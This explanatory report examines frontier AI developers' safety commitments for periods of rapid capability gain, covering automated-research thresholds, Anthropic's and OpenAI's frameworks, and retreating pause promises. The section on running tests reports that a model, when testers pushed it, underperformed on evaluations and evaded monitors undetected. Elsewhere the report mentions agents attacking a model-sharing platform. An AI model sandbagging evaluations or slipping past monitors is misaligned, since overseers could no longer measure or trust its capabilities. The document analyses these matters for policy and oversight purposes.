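# Safety commitments by frontier AI developers for periods of rapid capability gain

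## Why fast AI progress calls for its own commitments

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 the best known are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Each has a frontier safety policy, a public document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company watches for and what it will do when they appear. All three policies include the ability to do AI research, because a model that helps build its successor could make progress too fast for people to check. Commitments for that situation raise problems that ordinary product testing doesn't, most of which stem from a shortage of time.

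### Where a company can slow down

A company first pretrains a model, running a large computing cluster for weeks or months while a neural network learns to predict text and other data. Shorter rounds of post-training then turn the model into an assistant, or into an agent that can carry out long tasks by itself. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, add safeguards such as request filters, and usually let a few outsiders test it too. Employees often start using the model for their own work well before its public release, a stage known as internal deployment.

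Developers tend to release models in steps. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's model of that name on 30 September as "rolling out soon", then opened it to developers, businesses and consumers in a second post on 13 October. The company's work continues after release, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on monitoring after launch and action against accounts, as well as on training and outside testing.

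Outside testing can be short. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for its capability tests before release. It ran five tasks and assessed whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR called the work preliminary and did not try to judge the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches what people intend.

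A company that wants to slow down can do so at several points. It can postpone a training run or stop one partway. It can keep a finished model from its own staff, or let them use it for everything except building the next one. It can also delay release or sell only to some customers. Delaying release protects the public from that model, but it doesn't slow the loop in which AI improves AI, because that loop depends on internal deployment. A company could keep a promise to delay release and still train two more generations of models in the meantime.

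### Recursive self-improvement and crunch time

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, with varying degrees of human involvement. With the least automation, a model writes routine code and an engineer reviews it. With more automation, models run experiments, and then also decide which ones are worth running, while people set the goals. With full automation, an AI designs, trains and tests its successor without any human taking part.

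People use "recursive self-improvement" for different degrees of AI involvement in building AI, which explains some of the disagreement over whether it has begun. In June 2026, Anthropic reserved the term for systems that design and build their own successors with little human input, and said "we are not there yet" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*). By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry. He was using a looser standard than the June one, referring to AI's growing ability to build the next generation.

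Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who previously led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, uses the term "crunch time" for the period in which AI greatly speeds up AI research but people can still direct and correct it. Cotra discussed the ideas behind the term at length with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and is interested partly in what this AI labour could do for safety if companies directed it there. Developers can keep safety commitments only while someone is able to carry them out, so it is too late once people can no longer correct the systems.

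### Why speed matters

Suppose a thorough safety check takes three months. If a new generation of models arrives every twelve months, the company has nine months left to act on what it learns. If a new generation arrives every two months, then by the time the check ends, the company has finished the next model and is halfway through the one after, and nobody there is still using the model that was checked.

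The company could wait for each check before starting the next generation. This would lengthen the cycle from twelve months to fifteen in the slow case, a quarter longer, and from two months to five in the fast case, two and a half times as long. Keeping the same promise therefore slows the company proportionally far more when progress is fast, which is also when the company has most reason to keep it and its rivals have most to gain if it does. A developer's record of keeping safety promises when progress is slow is thus weak evidence that it will keep them when progress is fast.

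AI will surely speed up some of the checks as well. But the time it takes to arrange access for an outside evaluator, or for a researcher to decide what an odd result means, may not shrink as fast as the time it takes to write code. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

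Amodei argues that current models go wrong in instructive ways and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His essay's main example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An older objection to slowing down is that nobody would know what to do with the time. Amodei grants that this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so studying their alignment was like doing human psychology on bacteria.

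### Is progress speeding up?

The most direct evidence comes from a METR team that spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computing budgets, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and the team tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

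The estimate is uncertain and hard for outsiders to check. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that the details could help other developers go faster. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a steady rate with a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model. That reading no longer fits once the unreleased models are added. If this is right, the public would see an acceleration only some time after the company had.

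By contrast, the first two findings Google listed on this risk in October 2026 were that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. Then on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

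The two statements are in tension but do not flatly contradict each other. The newspaper describes the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is the near end of the range. Such help can matter a great deal to a lab without yet raising its overall rate of progress. But whether a promise that takes effect on "significant acceleration" would have applied may well depend on whether one relies on the October report or the November interview.

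As a third piece of evidence, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, a skill that many people had expected to stay human for longer than coding. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments on one graphics processor. Each of the eight open-ended AI research tasks allowed 40 hours of processor time, and 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task. The score is the time the best expert needs to reach a result divided by the time the model needs to reach the same result, so a model that needs 20 hours where the expert needs 40 scores 2.

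Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this ratio had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123.

The same study also contains the best argument for calm. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and looked only at the quality of the final result, the acceleration disappeared, and scores doubled about every fifteen months throughout. Models were reaching good answers sooner, but the quality of their final answers was not improving any faster than before. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 final submissions, and it identified none with a structural component new to the literature. Real research usually has no known scoring rule, and when they hid the rule on four tasks, efficiency fell by roughly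 half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Frontier research is larger and messier than the tasks in the study, so the result is strong evidence about experiments that need little computing and are easy to measure, but weaker evidence about frontier research as a whole.

It may be weaker still for safety research. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposed safety experiments, asking which of each pair experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agreed with the answer key an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even though Anthropic had looked for cases on which people agree. Because experts disagree this often, a model learning to pick safety experiments has a much less certain target than a measured test score. If AI then speeds up model development more than safety research, the backlog of safety work will grow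 with each generation of models.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply changed its forecasts between August and November 2026. In August, the group reported that its views had hardly changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). On 10 November, it said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

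METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single influence on the new forecast, so the forecast shouldn't count as independent confirmation of what METR found. The forecasters derived a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI from that report. The most aggressive of their August models had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The group's record is also mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The forecasters also assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown when they set their November dates, which excludes the kind of commitment discussed here.

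Sceptics doubt the whole framing. When Anthropic announced in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that this made the technology helpful rather than "a great leap". His objection is fair for a figure about code, but it is weaker against METR's estimate of how fast the models improve and against OpenAI's November record of how well its models predict text, which points the same way. On balance, some acceleration at Anthropic looks likely, but its size is uncertain by a factor of two or more, and nobody has shown that it extends to every developer.

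### The six parts of a commitment

A company does not have to settle that dispute before it promises something. It can promise to act if the acceleration comes, and if it never does, the promise costs little. But then a great deal depends on the wording. Take an invented example:

*Once a model matches our best researchers at planning experiments, we will keep it away from work on later models for at least 90 days, and until an outside evaluator confirms that our monitoring catches sabotage, unless a rival releases a stronger model first.*

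| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that brings the promise into force | A model matches the best researchers at planning experiments |
| Required action | What the company must do or stop doing | Keep the model away from work on later models |
| Size or duration | How much, or for how long | At least 90 days |
| Condition for ending it | What must be true before work resumes | The monitoring catches sabotage |
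| Who checks | The person or body that confirms the facts | An outside evaluator |
| Escape clause | Circumstances that release the company | A rival releases a stronger model |

Duration and ending condition are easy to confuse. A fixed period of ninety days would expire whether or not anyone had learned anything. An ending condition with no set duration might delay the company for years, or for less than a day if the company could declare its own monitoring adequate.

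Triggers are hard to write because a company and its evaluator can study the same model and disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

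Many public statements include only some of the parts of a commitment. Amodei describes pacing as "ensuring companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models", with outside evaluators to confirm it. That specifies an action and who would check it, but "adequate" leaves the duration open. Anthropic's remark in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause is a recommendation and doesn't commit the company to any action.

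If rivals are also producing a new generation every two months, one of them will quite likely release a stronger model within the 90 days. The escape clause in the example would then let the company proceed before its evaluator has finished.

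## Capability thresholds that trigger a commitment

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer says it needs further safeguards. A threshold for AI research can describe what a model can do, such as replace the company's researchers, or how fast AI is progressing. Developers use both descriptions because either alone could miss the start of crunch time. Models might be able to replace researchers while a chip shortage holds progress back, or the pace of progress might double while models still need people at every step. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) pointed out that research could speed up greatly before AI fully automated it.

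### The current wording

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) has a single threshold for automated research, which Anthropic's models can reach in two ways. They could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or there could be "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, for reasons probably related to the automation of AI research.

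Anthropic counts an acceleration as dramatic if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

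OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, identified by either a leading or a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), "sustainably for several months". At High, OpenAI must tighten security, and at Critical it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

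The framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying the same levels when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has one level for ability and one for pace. A model reaches the ability level if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the pace level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. In October 2026, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration, which is relevant to the pace level.

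Anthropic and OpenAI set very different thresholds for how much AI speeds up progress. If AI caused progress at both companies to settle at three times its old pace, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, but OpenAI's lagging indicator would never take effect, however long that pace lasted. OpenAI would then have to rely on its leading indicator, but its table of thresholds gives no test for "superhuman".

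### Calculating a speed-up

A company needs a unit of progress to say that progress has doubled. Anthropic has used effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Effective compute has risen K-fold if a new model improves on an old one by as much as the old one would have improved with K times the training compute. For example, doubling both training compute and algorithmic efficiency raises effective compute fourfold.

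Growth of this kind multiplies from year to year, so doubling the rate means squaring the yearly factor. Anthropic's current policy illustrates this with a baseline year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a ninefold rise in total. At double the rate, one year would bring an 81-fold rise, because 9 × 9 = 81. More generally:

*speed-up = log(present yearly factor) ÷ log(baseline yearly factor)*

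The ninefold figure is only an illustration. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, estimated that from 2018 to 2024 compute grew 4.2-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency grew 2.8-fold, and improvements after pretraining were worth another threefold, though Anthropic called this last estimate informal. Together these multiply to about 35-fold a year. The threshold was two years of such progress in one, or roughly a 1,000-fold rise. An 81-fold rise in one year equals two years of progress at the ninefold rate, but only about 1.2 years at the 35-fold rate.

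A hypothetical company's compute might still grow 4.2-fold a year while its algorithms improve eightfold and its post-training sixfold. Its estimate of how much it has sped up would depend on which of these it counts.

| What the company counts | Baseline yearly factor | Present yearly factor | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, algorithms and post-training | 35 | 202 | 1.5 |
| Compute and algorithms | 12 | 34 | 1.4 |
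| Algorithms and post-training | 8.4 | 48 | 1.8 |
| Algorithms alone | 2.8 | 8 | 2.0 |

Only the last row reaches a doubling. That row is a defensible measure, since AI researchers would affect algorithms most directly and the supply of chips depends on many other things. But Anthropic's threshold concerns aggregate capabilities, so the first row is the closest match, and by that measure the company is well short of the threshold.

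The choice of baseline years matters about as much. Suppose the 35-fold average came from growth of 20-fold a year in the first half of the period and 60-fold a year in the second. The company's present 202-fold rise would then be a speed-up of 1.8 against the early years and 1.3 against the later ones. Because Anthropic now compares with the fastest extended period it has seen, it would have to use 1.3. This guards against mistaking an ordinary fast period for a new trend, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach than it was under the old average.

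Anthropic also distinguishes the pace of progress from the productivity of researchers. If AI lets every engineer write code twice as fast, experiments may still take just as long to run, so progress need not double. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of policy changes that it meant aggregate capabilities.

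The July revision settled a harder case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress dry up at the same time, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the two trends might keep offsetting each other. That is reasonable as a guard against runaway acceleration, but less reassuring if the worry is that people no longer understand the research their next model depends on, which could happen at a constant pace. Anthropic's policy has a separate entry for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, which covers part of this second worry.

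The invented company's range of results is not unusually wide. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's own acceleration ranges from almost none to well past Anthropic's threshold, with the central figure at the threshold. The estimate concerns well-defined tasks, which are only a part of aggregate capabilities.

### Running the tests

OpenAI's framework requires automated tests before the company deploys any model that might plausibly reach a new threshold. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached that level. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, for example with outside evaluators. It bases its recommendation on all the evidence, so a high score alone doesn't determine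 the outcome, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

The testers try to draw out as much ability as they can by using a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since someone may later find a better way to use it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five tests of self-improvement. In the one closest to daily research, the model had to find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI reported that this was higher than the previous model's score but below its indicative threshold for High.

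In the other tests, Astra wrote fast low-level code for OpenAI's hardware, sped up the training of a small language model, improved open-source base models within five hours on a single processor, and competed on 72 machine-learning problems. OpenAI cautioned that success with a small training run did not show that Astra could design and operate one at the frontier. The tests as a whole have a similar limit, because they measure separate skills on tasks with known answers, while the High level concerns a model's effect on every researcher in the company. Someone still has to judge how much a given score would change the company's work.

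Tests also become outdated or prove to be flawed. OpenAI replaced one older test because models were nearing the maximum score, and another because some of its questions could not be answered under test conditions.

A shortcut in Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar problem. Anthropic could rule out both of its research thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that fails such tasks is very unlikely to replace a researcher, so the test was sensible while models still failed it. But passing it is little evidence that a model can do a researcher's whole job. Once models passed, Anthropic had to argue from weaker evidence about how far they still fell short.

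A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform without being detected. It was acting under instruction, so this doesn't show that it held back in the tests of research ability. OpenAI's framework calls for a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

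### How often companies test

Anthropic's original 2023 policy required testing after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after pretraining. Anthropic needed the three-month schedule because it had no good way to measure those improvements in terms of effective compute.

At the rates Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, improvements in compute and algorithms together raise effective compute about twelvefold a year, or fourfold roughly every seven months. If that pace doubled, effective compute would rise fourfold about every three and a half months. The compute rule therefore called for more frequent testing as progress sped up, without anyone having to declare an acceleration, while the interval in the three-month rule stayed the same.

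In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It said that the shorter interval had forced teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and disclosed that it had completed its latest round three days late. A three-day delay hardly matters for safety, but a company that struggles to test every three months when progress is slow will find it harder to keep up when new models arrive every two months.

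The February 2026 rewrite replaced the schedule of tests with a schedule of publications. Anthropic now issues a Risk Report, its overall assessment of the dangers from its models, every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model to the public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed.

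So Anthropic no longer has a numerical rule that brings the next assessment forward as models improve, and must judge for itself what is "significantly" more capable or more risky. The change has some justification, since Anthropic had described effective compute as a fairly new concept and its measurement as an open research question. But if a new generation of models arrives every two months, a company can go through three generations between reports six months apart, and only its own judgement would require an earlier analysis.

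OpenAI's framework ties testing to deployments rather than to a fixed interval. These include agents used only inside the company if they substantially extend what AI can do. Testing therefore keeps up when models arrive faster, as long as OpenAI recognises which internal uses require it.

### The verdicts of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded in 2026 that models they assessed had not reached their thresholds for AI research, Anthropic with declining confidence.

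On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the lower of its two research thresholds at the time, the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy, and the current text has no threshold for replacing a junior researcher. Anthropic now assesses whether its models could replace its whole research staff, a much higher bar.

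Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that the risk from any misaligned goals in the model was acceptable. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It would therefore be unfair to say that Anthropic simply escaped an awkward threshold. Still, a model might soon have crossed it, and the public lost an early test of how Anthropic would respond.

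In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR reviewed the argument, with access to some unpublished material, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR asked for better staff surveys and more indicators that would give advance warning of an acceleration.

In August, Anthropic still said it had not seen the doubling it was looking for, according to SiliconANGLE. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports. Its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in its models, including the unreleased Model 2, so their research ability became hardest to measure just as measuring it became more important. METR, which reviewed the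 company's July models, thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rated none of the three GPT-5.6 models High for self-improvement. Astra's debugging score in September was also below the indicative level. Five days after that score appeared, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI had said its AI agents did three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers.

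That ratio is hard to reconcile with the wording of the High level. A mid-career assistant for every researcher would add about one day of work per researcher per day, so the agents were doing three times that volume of work. OpenAI could reply that much of this work was routine, or that nobody would have paid an engineer to do it, and that the level is about impact. That may well be right, but 41 debugging tasks can't establish it. A study of how much longer the company's research would take without the agents would be better evidence.

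OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, which shows that the company will declare a threshold crossed. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours. That threshold was easier to judge than whether a model is a "superhuman research-scientist", because one can check whether an exploit works, and nobody has a comparably direct check for the research threshold.

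### Verdicts that arrive late

A company can measure a rate of progress only after some of the progress has happened. If a new generation appears every two months, observing three generations takes six months. In that time, the company makes a year's worth of progress at double the old pace, or two and a half years' worth at five times the old pace.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on an online forum, makes this objection to OpenAI's lagging indicator. It estimates that about three years of progress would accumulate before the indicator takes effect. At exactly five times the old pace, that much progress would take around seven months, which is a long reading of "several", although progress made while the pace was still building up would shorten that time. Three months at that pace would produce fifteen months of progress. The post also complains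 that OpenAI has not defined "several", which determines the size of the delay, or "generational improvement".

The post proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body measures a model's time horizon at more than two months. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. This threshold would be more precise than OpenAI's wording and wouldn't require months of observation. But evaluators would need tasks that take a skilled person months, and reliable estimates of how long those tasks take people. METR already finds the relevant abilities harder to measure as models improve.

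The developers have partly anticipated the problem of delay. Anthropic's threshold applies if the company *expects* a doubling, even before it observes one. OpenAI has its leading indicator, and its framework calls for extreme caution with models that it forecasts will reach Critical. Forecasts can be early enough, but they are easier to dispute than measurements, and a company under commercial pressure will decide whether its own forecast is strong enough to act on.

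A developer can also decide whether a model has crossed a threshold after the model has started work. Anthropic's 30-day limit starts when it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risk, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. Its Risk Reports must review decisions made between reports to deploy such models internally, but only after the fact. OpenAI was already training and testing Astra when it concluded on 7 August that the model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and only then did it extend its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If the threshold concerns research ability, a model could help build its successor before the developer reaches a decision. OpenAI has since introduced alignment tests that Astra models must pass before staff use them, but these address how a model behaves, not how much it speeds up research.

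A company may change a threshold instead of acting on it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects a lab to do this, or otherwise ignore the crossing, if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless. Mowshowitz also expects labs to act if a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, and would like them to honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. Anthropic had not declared its threshold crossed when it revised the wording in April and July 2026. It gave reasons both times, conceding in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", but both revisions ruled out readings under which it would have crossed the threshold sooner.

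## Promises to halt if safeguards are not ready

A capability threshold matters only if the developer has promised to act when a model crosses it. Such a promise is usually a conditional commitment of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y before going further". People who disagree about whether a danger will arise can still agree on what to do if it does. A manager who thinks AI will never automate research can agree to the commitment because they never expect to have to act on it, while a colleague who expects automation within two years gets a written plan.

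The agreement is also fragile because the manager signed it when the promise seemed to require no sacrifice. If models start to approach the threshold, the sacrifice starts to look real and that reason disappears. Such promises are therefore easiest to make years in advance, and they become hardest to keep just before they take effect. Keeping them also requires agreement that the danger has arrived, including among people who disagreed about whether it would.

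### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its charter, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. The charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared a late race to AGI that left no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition.

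If OpenAI kept this promise, the leading project would have one less rival pressing it to hurry and more people working on its safety. But OpenAI alone judges how close a rival is and whether the rival's values are sound, and the charter doesn't oblige it to publish either judgement. In its November forecast, the AI Futures Project gave roughly even odds that AI more capable than AGI, as OpenAI defines it, would arrive in less than two years. If that forecast is roughly right, at least one company may already meet the charter's typical condition. OpenAI could reply that it expects to reach AGI first, or that it doesn't consider the leading rival safety-conscious enough.

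OpenAI has not withdrawn the clause. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it as one of the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. More recent statements leave it out. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), set out five principles in *Our principles*, and in June OpenAI (2026) said those five guide its work. Altman comes closest to the clause when he says he expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't say what would trigger such a collaboration, and he doesn't mention ceasing to compete.

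Altman also committed to being transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he didn't explain in the new principles what happened to the clause. The charter was still on OpenAI's website after he published them, so the clause formally stands, but it is a poor guide to what OpenAI would do.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause making its models more capable, or delay their release, whenever either outpaced its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. The company called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting a British government proposal, and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

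Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level required containment measures before Anthropic could train or store a model, and deployment measures before anyone, including its own staff, could use it. Because the promise covered training and internal deployment as well as public release, it could have slowed the loop in which AI improves AI.

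Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the level that would trigger a warning and the level it considered dangerous, and it tested after every fourfold increase. A model just below the warning level at one test could therefore be scaled up until the next without reaching the dangerous level.

Anthropic promised to pause training and investigate if a test gave a warning before the containment measures were ready. If the test was too cautious, the company would write a better one and update its policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model),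 and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic's 2023 policy made little allowance for what rivals did. The company could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments. It added in a footnote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that didn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

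Later versions of Anthropic's policy relaxed the promise to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, a broader exception began with the policy's second version. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the exception applied if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and its actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and work to persuade the US government to regulate. The exception appeared only in a footnote, but it meant that by 2025 the promise to pause already depended on what rivals did.

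### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic withdrew the promise in its original form on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic will argue for the industry recommendations, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

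For automated AI research, Anthropic's own list consists mostly of tasks, while the industry list sets a result to achieve, so a company could complete the first without meeting the second. Anthropic says it will fund ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for trouble, assess its models' alignment systematically, and improve its internal attempts to break its own safeguards. The industry list says a developer should be able to make a "strong argument" that using or stealing its models will not make anyone, even with a leading state's backing, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the models have acquired dangerous goals.

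Anthropic is also least confident about its plan for automated research, the capability that would bring on crunch time. There it expects only to "lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks". For simpler chemical and biological weapons, and for sabotage by its own models, it expects to meet the industry standard continuously, though it gives no guarantee.

Anthropic now lists many of the planned measures in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of goals that it grades itself on and doesn't treat as hard commitments. It says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it fell short. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic used the first roadmap to set a goal of world-class internal testing of safeguards by January 2027, and anticipated that automated research could arrive as soon as early 2027.

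The new Risk Reports replace a pass-or-fail test with an overall judgement. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards met the required standard or restrict the model and further scaling. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must disclose whether it has crossed its thresholds and whether it meets its own industry recommendations. It must then explain why the benefits justify the risk. But Anthropic can report that the risk is high and still proceed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether to do so.

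The procedure becomes stricter if Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to a danger other companies' models already pose. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults about the policy, must then also approve the report. Anthropic must also compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

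These precautions make sense, because every company can argue that it adds little to the risk its rivals already pose. Suppose five developers' models each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Each developer can truthfully report that it raises the risk only from eight points to ten, but if all five go ahead on that basis, the world still faces the full ten. In 2023 Anthropic refused to use rivals' models to justify its own, but by 2026 it had a formal procedure for making that argument.

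### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the policy contains what remains of Anthropic's promise to pause. The promise applies only once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. After that, it depends on Anthropic's competitors.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
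| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk | To delay until its own risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs, as far as it can tell |
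| At least one close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |
| Too little evidence to tell | To use its best judgement, with no promise to delay |

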